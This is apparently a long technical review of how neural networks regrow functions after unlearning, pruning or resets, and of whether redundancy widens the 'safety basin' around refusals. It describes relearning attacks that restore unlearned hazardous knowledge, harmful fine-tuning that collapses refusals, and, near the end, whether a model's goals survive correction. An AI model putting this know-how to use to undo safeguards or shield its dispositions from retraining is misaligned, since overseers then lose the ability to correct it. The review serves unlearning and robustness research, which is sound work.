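When training resumes, a damaged network often regains a lost function quickly. This regrowth can have three sources. The training data may still reward the function, in which case even a new network would learn it. Surviving weights may store part of it, which leaves the network less to learn. Or the network may have related features, learned for other purposes, that it can adapt with small changes. For instance, a network that recognizes wolves and cats probably needs little training to recognize dogs.

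To tell these sources apart, researchers need a control network that never learned the function but is trained on the same data for the same time. The control should have learned everything else the damaged network learned, so that both have the same neighboring features. Any ability the control gains comes from those features and the data, so only regrowth beyond that level is evidence of surviving weights. A second control, which starts from random weights, can show how much of the function a network learns from the data alone.

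Suppose that after 100 training steps the damaged network performs the function correctly 80% of the time, the network that never learned it 50%, and the random network 10%. Then about 10 percentage points come from the data alone, 40 from neighboring features, and 30 from surviving weights. This split is rough because the sources can reinforce one another.

### Regrowth without any remnants

The first control can relearn a class surprisingly well. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had been retrained without one of their classes and scored 0% on it. One relearning method then raised their accuracy on the missing class to about 66% on CIFAR-10, with results ranging from 20% to 89%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, accuracy reached about 85%, compared with 88% for the original network. These networks had no remnants of the class,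 so an unlearned network's recovery to 85% on TinyImageNet would not be evidence that unlearning had failed.

How much the control regrows also depends on the relearning method. A second method reached only about 12% on CIFAR-10, though it did as well as the first on TinyImageNet. The control and the unlearned network therefore have to be retrained with the same method.

*UNO* (2025) measures regrowth in image generators relative to such a control:

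excess regrowth = (share of forgotten images from the unlearned model) − (share from a model retrained without them)

After 50 training updates, every unlearned model exceeded the control on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and fell below it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Falling below the control doesn't mean the unlearning was perfect, because it may have left behind weights that hinder learning, which a network that had never seen the images would not have.

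### Recovery of items left out of retraining

Sometimes a function returns even though nothing in the retraining data rewards it, so the data can't be the source. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported the first example in 1986. When they retrained a damaged network on some of the items it had once learned, its performance also improved on the items they had left out.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) explains how retraining can restore a lost function in a simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each learned item restricts the weights to combinations that give the right output for it. Noise moves the weights away from these combinations. Retraining on one item then moves the weights to the nearest combination that is right for that item, which often brings them closer to their old values.

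For example, suppose a network with two weights has learned two items. Item A has inputs (1, 0) and a target of 1, and item B has inputs (0.8, 0.6) and a target of 1.4. Setting both weights to 1 gets both items right.

| | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning both items | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After noise | 1.3, 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on B only | 1.012, 0.984 | 0.012 | 0 |

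Item A has almost fully recovered, though the network was retrained only on B. This doesn't always happen. If the noise had instead moved the weights to 1.1 and 0.5, retraining on B would have raised the error on A from 0.1 to 0.276. Stone and Jupp calculated that with two weights and randomly chosen items, retraining on one item helps the other 68% of the time. They proved that the chance is always above one half, and that it approaches certainty in large networks if the numbers of items retrained and not retrained grow in proportion to the number of weights.

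They also worked out how much recovery to expect. Under their assumptions, noise gives each item an average squared error of 1. Retraining on n₂ items in a network with n weights lowers the average error on each remaining item by

n₂ / n

With 100 weights, retraining on 90 items removes 90% of the error on the items left out of retraining. With 1,000 weights and the same total amount of noise, it removes only 9%. Each retrained item corrects the weights in one of n directions, where n is the number of weights, and leaves the noise in the other directions. Spare weights, which can help a network tolerate damage, therefore weaken this kind of regrowth.

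This recovery differs from ordinary generalization, in which learning some items helps with others because they follow a common rule. The targets in Stone and Jupp's model are random, so a network that never learned item A can't learn anything about it from item B. They also proved that learning a set of new items produces less recovery on average than relearning old ones. As an extreme example, they suggest that if someone had stored French and unicycling in the same neurons and forgotten both, practicing the unicycle could improve their French.

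Their proofs cover only linear networks, but *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) had already found the effect in networks with a hidden layer. Items left out of retraining recovered even when the network did not generalize to items it had never learned. The amount of recovery also varied with how far retraining moved the weights back toward their old values. Both findings suggest that the recovery comes from surviving weights.

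### Unlearned facts that return together

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used retraining to test unlearning. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't easily be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so any fact the model recovered without being retrained on it must still have been in the weights.

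Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on material to keep; training on wrong answers; and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal vectors when it reads unwanted material. They gave the unlearned and original models the same retraining, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test questions by the original's. For facts from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities.

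But the recovery rate has a high floor because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scores 60% and guessing scores 25%, a model that has lost all the knowledge still has a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% is well above that, but it doesn't mean 88% of the knowledge survived.

The best control would have been a model that never learned the facts, but for pretrained facts this would require training a large model again from scratch. Deeb and Roger could run this control for a set of invented birthdays because they had taught them to the model through fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered at most 31.2% of the test questions correctly after retraining on the other questions.

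On these birthdays, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays would have a rate of about 31% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so these two methods left little that retraining could recover. The rate was high after RMU, the third method. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

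Stone and Jupp's formula can't explain why the pretrained facts return. With 628 retrained items and 8 billion weights, it predicts that retraining would remove less than a ten-millionth of the error. Each question contains many tokens, and language models aren't linear, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The formula assumes that the damage is random noise in every direction. Unlearning probably changes the weights in a few directions that affect many facts at once, so undoing the change for some facts undoes it for the others too.

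A test with deliberately hidden facts fits this explanation. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by training only the second half. The first half was unchanged, so the facts must have remained there. Suppression reduced accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

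If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even though the network still contained them.

### Which training data bring the facts back

Training on text about a different subject can also restore unlearned material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, concluded that closely related text restores the most. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that BLUR's related datasets were also larger, so models trained on them received more updates. When the researchers allowed every dataset the same number of updates and compared the best result from each, most of the related text's advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

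Yoon and colleagues then compared retraining on the same subject with retraining on the same sentence form. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They tested it by asking for each forgotten author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. The first retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

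Training on similarly worded questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors, even though only the same-author questions contained those names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, the similarly worded questions restored the names within a few updates, while the same-author questions restored none. Practice in answering that kind of question was evidently more useful than seeing a name again.

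A likely explanation is that unlearning had partly suppressed a way of answering that all the name questions shared. Yoon and colleagues found that training on the similarly worded questions changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers. When they rephrased the material in many ways before unlearning it, later training restored less of it.

Two models can seem to have forgotten something equally well and still differ in how easily it returns with retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's retraining test to versions of a model that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts and predicted ordinary text about equally well. The versions that had also undergone a procedure called MCU recovered less on both datasets tested.

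### Regrowth after pruning

Retraining can also restore a function after researchers delete the neurons most closely associated with it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) fine-tuned three small language models to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half and retrained the models on the labeling task.

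They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many names the model finds with how many of its labels are correct. The table gives scores for all types of names:

| Model and pruning | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
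| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained most of it in two epochs, or passes through the training data. In DistilGPT2, however, pruning the place-name neurons did much less harm than pruning the same number at random. The ranking had apparently missed many of the neurons most important to the task, so DistilGPT2's rapid recovery is weak evidence of regrowth.

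Lo and colleagues also found that the last layer of DistilBERT originally had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after pruning and retraining, a layer nearer the middle did. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because pruning had removed many neurons from the last layer and some of the remaining neurons must always rank at the top.

Neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most strongly to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Bronze" again and to words connected with places. This suggests that the model adapted neighboring features, although Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's old and new concepts is unclear.

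The speed of the recovery doesn't show that any of the pruned concept survived. Training on the labeled data targeted the function directly, and the models regained most of it in two epochs, only slightly faster than the three they originally needed to learn the task. A suitable control would prune the same neurons from the pretrained model before it learned the labeling task, then train it for the same time. If it did equally well, the data and the pretrained features would be enough to explain the recovery.

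### Resets that rely on regrowth

Some training methods deliberately reset part of a network and rely on further training to restore its useful functions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn, and often trains many times on a stored record of its past experience. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a problem with this repeated training that they called the primacy bias, in which an agent can fit its earliest experiences so closely that it later learns poorly from new ones. They periodically reset the agent's last layers, or in some cases the whole network, but kept the stored experience. Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered quickly, often to a higher level than before.

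The stored experience still included the rewards for good actions, so the agent could relearn the skill from that data, reusing features from the early layers where they had survived. Nikishin and colleagues also found that a new agent could learn well from experience that a struggling agent had collected. In this case, the new agent did better than the struggling one, whose weights from earlier training had hindered its learning.

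Zhou and colleagues proposed a more general version in the same year, called forget-and-relearn training. It alternates between partly erasing what a network has learned and training it again on the same data. For image classifiers, repeatedly resetting the later layers improved accuracy on new images. They suggest that features useful in many situations return each time, while features that fit chance patterns in the training data tend to disappear.

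Repeated resets can strongly favor functions that return reliably, even if each reset has a modest effect. Suppose one function has a 95% chance of returning after each reset, another has a 50% chance, and a function that fails to return once is lost for good. After ten resets, the first has about a 60% chance of surviving and the second about a 0.1% chance.

### Why some functions return and others do not

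How strongly training rewards a function depends on how often the function is useful and how much it helps each time. A function that lowers the loss by 0.1 on every example lowers the average loss by 0.1, while one that lowers it by 2 on one example in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0002. The first function has 500 times the effect, so after a reset it will probably return much sooner, and training may end before the second returns.

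Further training can restore a function that the data don't reward, but only if it shares weights with a function that the data do reward. The unlearned facts came back this way when the model was trained to answer questions about other facts.

The weights that survive a reset matter most when more than one behavior fits the training data. Suppose an agent learned to follow a green arrow to the exit of a maze, and in all its stored experience the arrow is green and points to the exit. After a reset, the agent could learn to follow either green objects or arrows and earn the same rewards. If its early layers still detect green much better than they detect arrows, it will probably learn to follow green objects. Its behavior would look fully restored on the old mazes, even if it had previously followed arrows of any color.

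### Noise followed by imitation

To remove a function, a developer can damage the whole network and then repair it with training that doesn't reward the function. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model.

Their first experiment isolated the effect of surviving weights. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random weights, to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. Both learned to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly.

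When Lee and colleagues trained the models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. The student that had started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. Both students had imitated the same teacher on the same data, so the difference between them must come from what remained in the bilingual student's weights. A model can therefore retain much of a language even when its outputs look exactly as if it had never learned it.

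Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method called UNDO, which has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted capability with an existing unlearning method.
2. Disturb every weight of the suppressed model.
3. Train the disturbed model to imitate the suppressed one.

The second step replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. For a weight of 0.05 and a random draw of 0.04, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 give

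0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0224

Noise alone can bring back a suppressed ability, as it did in the models that Tice and colleagues tested. Here, the third step prevents this, because the student learns from a teacher in which the ability remains suppressed. The student has to regain what the teacher still does, but training on the teacher's outputs should not restore the suppressed ability.

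Lee and colleagues tested the method by trying to retrain each model on the unwanted capability with ten different learning rates and keeping the best result. They measured resistance on a scale where 0 means that the capability returned as easily as after ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that it was as hard to teach as in a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. If retraining brought these two models to 80% and 20% on multiplication problems, for example, an UNDO model that reached 35% would score

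(35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75

Both resistance and compute rose with α. For Korean, they rose together roughly in a straight line, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, resistance improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. β mattered much less than α.

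The results depend on how well the unwanted skill is suppressed before distillation. In the arithmetic test, the teacher was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. After suppression with RMU, its accuracy was 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to lose. With another method, it was 80% and 1.3%. Distillation from the RMU teacher still made relearning harder than unlearning alone did, but the improvement was smaller than with the other method.

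The method also did less well on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge that the WMDP test measures. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

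The settings in this experiment support their explanation. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, the second step multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. This step destroyed no information, because dividing the weights by 0.75 would restore the suppressed model exactly. Any lasting removal must have come from the distillation that followed, as the student rebuilt its abilities and overwrote old weights. A shorter distillation would leave more of the old weights in place.

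### When a partial reset is permanent

Resetting the part of a network that seems to hold a function is not enough to remove the function permanently. The rest of the network may store some of it, or contain features that training can easily adapt to rebuild it. A developer also has to retrain the network after the reset, which can bring the function back if the data or the teacher reward it or something that shares its weights.

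A network can relearn a function from suitable data after any reset. The English-only model also learned some Korean when Lee and colleagues trained it on Korean text. A reset can at most remove the head start that the network gets from having learned the function before.

A partial reset therefore removes a function permanently only if the repaired network relearns it no faster than a network that never learned it, and later training doesn't reward it. Developers can test the first condition by comparing the repaired network with the never-trained control. They should use several kinds of retraining data and several learning rates, because a function that doesn't return under one combination may return under another. The second condition depends on everyone who trains the model afterward.

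## Whether redundancy widens the basin around a trained behavior

A behavior survives a change to a network's weights if the new weights still lie in the behavior's basin, the region of weight space around the trained network where the behavior stays nearly unchanged. Redundancy can widen this basin, because a network with extra copies of the parts behind a behavior may still work after losing some of them, but it can also narrow it. The effect depends on how the network combines the copies and how the weights move.

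The basin of one behavior can be very different from that of the overall loss. Because the loss is an average over many kinds of text, a network can lose a rarely used behavior while its loss hardly changes. The loss can also rise while a behavior survives. For example, a model may still refuse a harmful request even though its original wording of the refusal has become less probable.

Two behaviors of the same model can also fail under different changes to its weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of a Llama 2 chat model both ways along one random direction, by 25% of their overall size. On one side, the model still solved a word problem about a company's spending but began to explain how to create and distribute viruses. On the other side, it refused to write about viruses but responded that the word problem was unclear.

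### Three measures of width

Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move a short distance. It differs by direction, and a network has as many perpendicular directions as it has weights. If every weight receives independent random noise with variance s², then

average rise in loss ≈ ½ × s² × (sum of the curvatures in all perpendicular directions)

This holds only for small changes. Curvature also provides no information about a pass-or-fail score, which can stay perfectly flat until the behavior fails.

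A second measure is how much random noise the behavior tolerates. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) say a model has a basin of size σ for a given test if adding noise with standard deviation σ to every weight lowers its average score by no more than a small tolerance.

The third measure is the distance to failure in the worst direction, which is the length of the shortest move that makes the behavior fail. This distance can be tiny even if the behavior survives long moves in nearly every other direction.

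All three measures depend on the scale of the weights. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. Noise of a fixed size then disturbs the doubled layer less, relative to its weights, and the halved layer more. Peng and colleagues therefore scale the noise to the size of each layer's weights, while Chen and colleagues add equally strong noise to every weight.

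### When copies help and when they hurt

Suppose that a behavior depends on the sum of k weights, each equal to 1/k, and that the loss is the squared difference between this sum and 1. If each weight receives independent noise with variance s², the variances add up:

average loss = k × s²

More copies make the behavior less robust, because each one adds as much noise as a single large weight would. If the noise is proportional to each weight, however, its standard deviation is only s/k per weight, and

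average loss = k × (s/k)² = s²/k

Now more copies make the behavior more robust. The table compares one weight of 1 with four weights of ¼ under these and two other disturbances:

| Disturbance | Average loss with one weight | Average loss with four weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 on each weight | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Noise of 10% of each weight | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Random move with a total length of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
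| Worst move with a total length of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If a behavior depends only on the sum of four weights, there are three flat directions, along which the sum stays the same, and one stiff direction. For example, raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 leaves the sum unchanged, but lowering all four by 0.1 reduces it by 0.4. With k weights, there are k − 1 flat directions, and the stiff direction gets stiffer as k grows. A network can therefore have many flat directions because of redundancy and still be easy to disrupt along the stiff one.

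Rounding error falls between noise that is the same size for every weight and noise that is proportional to each weight. The largest weight in a block sets the rounding step, so dividing a signal among smaller weights reduces the error only if it also makes that largest weight smaller.

Copies that share a load have no strength to spare. Suppose instead that each of the k weights equals 1, that any one of them is enough, and that the network caps their sum at 1. The sum before the cap is k, so it can fall by k − 1 before the output changes. With independent noise of standard deviation s on each weight, the sum varies by s√k, and the distance to failure is

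(k − 1) / (s√k) standard deviations

With k = 4 and s = 0.5, the margin is three standard deviations, so the behavior fails about once in 740 draws. A single copy has no margin, so it falls below 1 in half of draws.

But most of this protection comes from the extra strength rather than the number of copies. A single weight of 4 has the same margin of 3, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have to reach six standard deviations to erase it. The single weight is also safer against the worst-case change, because it has to move by 3 before it fails, while the four copies fail at a Euclidean distance of 1.5 if each shrinks by 0.75.

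Separate copies do better than a single large weight when the noise is proportional to the weights. The single weight of 4 then receives noise of 2 and fails about 7% of the time, while the four copies still fail once in 740 draws. Separate copies also do better when the damage deletes a whole weight, because any three of them can still produce the behavior.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues measured the basin around refusals in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They moved the weights along random directions and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. They counted a request as a successful attack if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

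All four models remained about as safe as before within some distance of their original weights, but beyond that distance the attack success rate rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call this flat region with a steep edge the safety basin. The basin also appeared when they used another language model to judge the answers and when they tested a second set of harmful requests. A Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights had a wider basin than the 7-billion version, though this compares only two models.

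To summarize a basin in one number, they introduced the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate)

The average covers moves of up to half the size of each layer's weights, in both directions. A model that blocks every attack up to a move of 0.4 times that layer's weight size, and none beyond it, scores 80. A model that blocks 80% of attacks at every distance also scores 80, so the score mixes the width of the basin with its depth.

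Results from the outer part of the measured range are also weak evidence about safety. The Llama 2 model stopped writing fluently at moves of more than about 0.4, and nonsense counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases. After smaller moves, the model could be both fluent and unsafe, as the virus example shows.

The width of the basin depends on the model's input as well as its weights. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the VISAGE score of one Mistral model from 74 to 21. For another version of Mistral, it fell only from 82 to 65.

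### Basins for separate abilities

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was specific to safety, because scores on three school and college subjects changed gradually and were sometimes highest at weights other than the original ones. Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities too when they tested general knowledge, math, programming and refusals in Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models. They attributed the disagreement to how the two groups scored the answers. The landscape looked smooth when they measured the probability of the right answer, but flat with a steep edge when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

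Part of the flatness therefore comes from the scoring, because noise can reduce the right answer's lead without changing the score. But noise did change the models' outputs. On one harmful request, noisy versions of Qwen2.5-7B still refused but worded their refusals differently, even though each always chose the most probable token.

In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much smaller. At the edges of some basins, performance declined over a range of noise levels. Qwen's programming score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 with noise of 0.003 on each weight, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

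Chen and colleagues then searched for the direction of weight change that would do the most damage. All the abilities collapsed at the shortest distance tested. The region around the model is therefore wide in most directions but extremely narrow in at least one.

### Whether copies cause the width

The strongest hint that redundancy widens basins is that larger models, which have more room for copies, have wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had almost no basin, and the basins of the 32-billion model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion model. However, Chen and colleagues added equally strong noise to every weight, and splitting a behavior across copies without increasing its total strength makes it less robust to such noise. If redundancy explains the result, the copies together must be stronger than the behavior requires. Larger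 models might also just be more confident in their answers, which would protect them without any copies, as in the example of the single weight of 4.

Basin width has also varied without any known change in redundancy. Models of similar size had safety basins of different widths, and in a small model that Chen and colleagues trained, the basin widened gradually during pretraining. Redundant copies may have formed during that time, but nobody counted them.

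Research on dropout comes closest to connecting redundancy with basin width. *Dropout in Training Neural Networks* (2021) reports that dropout leads to flatter minima than ordinary gradient descent. The random variation that dropout adds to training is larger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. This would tend to push a network out of sharp regions, and could do so without creating redundant copies.

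*Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) derives both flatness and something like redundancy from the same theory and supports both with experiments. With dropout on the last hidden layer, neurons tend to form groups whose weights point in similar directions, so the neurons in each group are near-copies of one another. If several neurons respond identically, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Changing the individual weights while keeping that sum fixed leaves the output the same, which creates flat directions. But shifting all the weights by the same amount still changes the output, and the effect grows with the number of neurons.

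Dropout thus seems to produce near-copies and flat minima together. The penalty that dropout adds to the loss could cause both, so this doesn't establish that the copies cause the flatness.

Redundancy can also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. Suppose one network performs a function with component A, another performs it with component B, and either component is enough. Starting from the first network, one could strengthen B until both components work, then weaken A to nothing, without the function ever failing. Chen and colleagues suggest that low-loss paths between equivalent solutions may partly explain the basins, but leave this to future work. Such a path could be long and narrow, so the behavior could survive large changes along it and still not tolerate noise.

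A more direct test would be to find the backups for a behavior, remove them while the main components still work, and measure the basin again. If the backups had widened the basin, it should now be narrower, even though removing them barely changed the behavior of the otherwise intact model. None of these experiments did this, so they provide evidence about the basin's width but at most suggest that redundancy widens it.

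### Why random directions say little about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning follows the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the training loss fastest. In the summed model, a gradient that weakens the behavior changes all k weights equally, so training moves them exactly along the stiff direction and not along any of the k − 1 flat ones.

The gap is far larger in a real network. For a short move, the change in a behavior's score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the move and the score's own gradient. In a model with 7 billion weights, this cosine is typically about

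1 / √7,000,000,000 ≈ 1/84,000

for a random direction. A random move therefore has to be about 84,000 times as long as one along the gradient to change the score as much. Training on other data follows a different gradient, but a cosine of only 0.01 would still make it about 840 times as effective as a random move.

The distances that Chen and colleagues report are consistent with this. They put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at about 251, which corresponds to noise of 0.003 on every weight. Their estimates of the basin's size vary, but they use this one for distances. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moved the weights by 3.1 or less. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them by 0.071, yet safety collapsed rapidly along that direction while the other abilities stayed intact. Chen and colleagues also write that common fine-tuning always stays inside the basin, but one of their examples,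 a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had moved by 359.

They also prove a bound that holds in every direction. It applies to a model with noise of standard deviation σ on its weights. If such a model has an average score of p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, the average score afterward is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the bound guarantees a score of 61% after a move of 0.003 but only 2% after a move of 0.01. At 0.071, the shortest fine-tuning distance in their comparison, it guarantees practically nothing. A wide basin for random noise can thus provide a real guarantee against fine-tuning, but only over distances much shorter than those of actual training runs.

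Peng and colleagues showed that the basin gives little protection in practice. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 0.2% to 85%. For Vicuna, which has a narrower basin by their VISAGE measure, the rate rose from 2.5% to 89%. They take this difference as evidence that VISAGE predicts the risk of fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak because they compared only two models and the results were so similar. When they mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, both models remained safe, so the mix of training data mattered much more than the width of the basin.

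Chen and colleagues argue that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because training meant to improve a model should do less harm than blind noise. Their own measurements contradict this. They pretrained a language model with 127 million weights in several ways, then either added noise or fine-tuned it, and measured its loss on the original kind of text. In the table, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and fine-tuning moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the noise did:

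| Pretraining method | Intact | With noise | Fine-tuned on math | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 3.68 | 5.99 | 7.00 |
| Mild dropout noise | 3.06 | 3.25 | 9.04 | 9.71 |
| Strong dropout noise | 3.23 | 3.30 | 5.21 | 6.32 |
| Sharpness-aware | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Noise on the weights | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.56 | 3.71 |

The dropout here multiplies activations by random factors around 1 instead of switching them off. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights. A loss of 3.05 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7 is like choosing among about 1,100.

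Mild dropout and SAM gave nearly the same tolerance to random noise, but after fine-tuning on math, the dropout model's loss was 9.04 and the SAM model's was 3.66. The mild dropout model also forgot more than the standard one after fine-tuning on either of the other two datasets that Chen and colleagues tried. Tolerance to random noise is evidently a poor predictor of how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, although training with noise on the weights improved both noise tolerance and retention.

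Later studies of safety basins also found that the direction of a weight change matters. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its chat version to get the direction in which safety training had moved them. Models stayed safe over much longer moves along this direction than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on data with up to 20% harmful examples, adding a penalty for moves away from the safety direction. On average, 4.1% of answers were unsafe, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and accuracy on the intended task was about the same. But the penalty may also have made the weights move less overall, so direction alone may not explain the benefit.

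Fine-tuning can narrow the basin too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples. The model's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 with randomly chosen examples, to 48.8 with those that produced the largest gradients, and to 65.5 with those that produced middling ones. Some of the decline reflects a shallower basin. With the large-gradient examples, the attack success rate at the center rose by 16 points, which could account for over half of the 30-point fall if it rose equally everywhere. The rest would be narrowing, so a model that has stayed safe through one round of fine-tuning may have less room for the next.

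### Flattening the loss around an unlearned model

If fine-tuning follows steep directions, a developer who wants a behavior to last should flatten those in particular. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested this with unlearning, where the behavior to preserve is the suppression of hazardous knowledge. They combined negative preference optimization with SAM. Each training step works as follows:

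1. Compute the gradient g of the forget loss, which is low when the model has suppressed the knowledge.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ along g, which brings the knowledge back as quickly as possible.
3. Compute the gradient again at these shifted weights.
4. Use that gradient to update the original weights.

To a first approximation, this minimizes

forget loss + ρ × (length of g)

so training favors weights where the knowledge is suppressed and the slope back toward it is gentle. The distance has to suit the task. With ρ = 0.001, SAM helped little, and with ρ = 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning. Fan and colleagues used 0.01.

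They also tried averaging the forget loss over random noise on the weights, which flattens the loss in random directions instead of the worst one. They then retrained each model on a few examples of the forgotten material. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions of the WMDP test, where guessing scores 25%:

| Retraining | Ordinary unlearning | With random noise | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
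| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |

SAM delayed the return of the knowledge but didn't prevent it. It did at least as well as random noise in every case and much better when retraining repeated the same 20 examples, as expected if the worst directions matter most. SAM also slowed recovery when the retraining data were news articles, math problems or movie reviews. General knowledge fell from 44% to 42%. Some of the accuracy recovered on the biology questions may be new learning, since Fan and colleagues had no control model that never had the knowledge.

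These results concern only width, because Fan and colleagues changed the slope of the loss and did not test whether the suppression had copies. They also found that the width has to cover the weights that later training can change. Even when both methods used SAM, RMU, which alters only three layers, resisted relearning less well than negative preference optimization. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the layers that RMU leaves alone, which retraining can also change.

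## Whether goals and dispositions are protected in this way

Most measurements of redundancy and self-repair concern single tokens, facts or test scores. The argument that a goal or disposition has the same protection depends on five premises:

1. Many parts of the network carry the disposition together.
2. Those parts have spare copies, or later components make up for their loss.
3. The copies or the repair work in the situations where the disposition matters.
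4. The damage stays within what they can absorb.
5. Later training does not work against whatever survives.

The argument requires all five to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But a disposition can also survive when the argument fails, for example because the damage misses the weights the disposition depends on, so survival alone is weak evidence of redundancy.

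### A goal represented in eleven places

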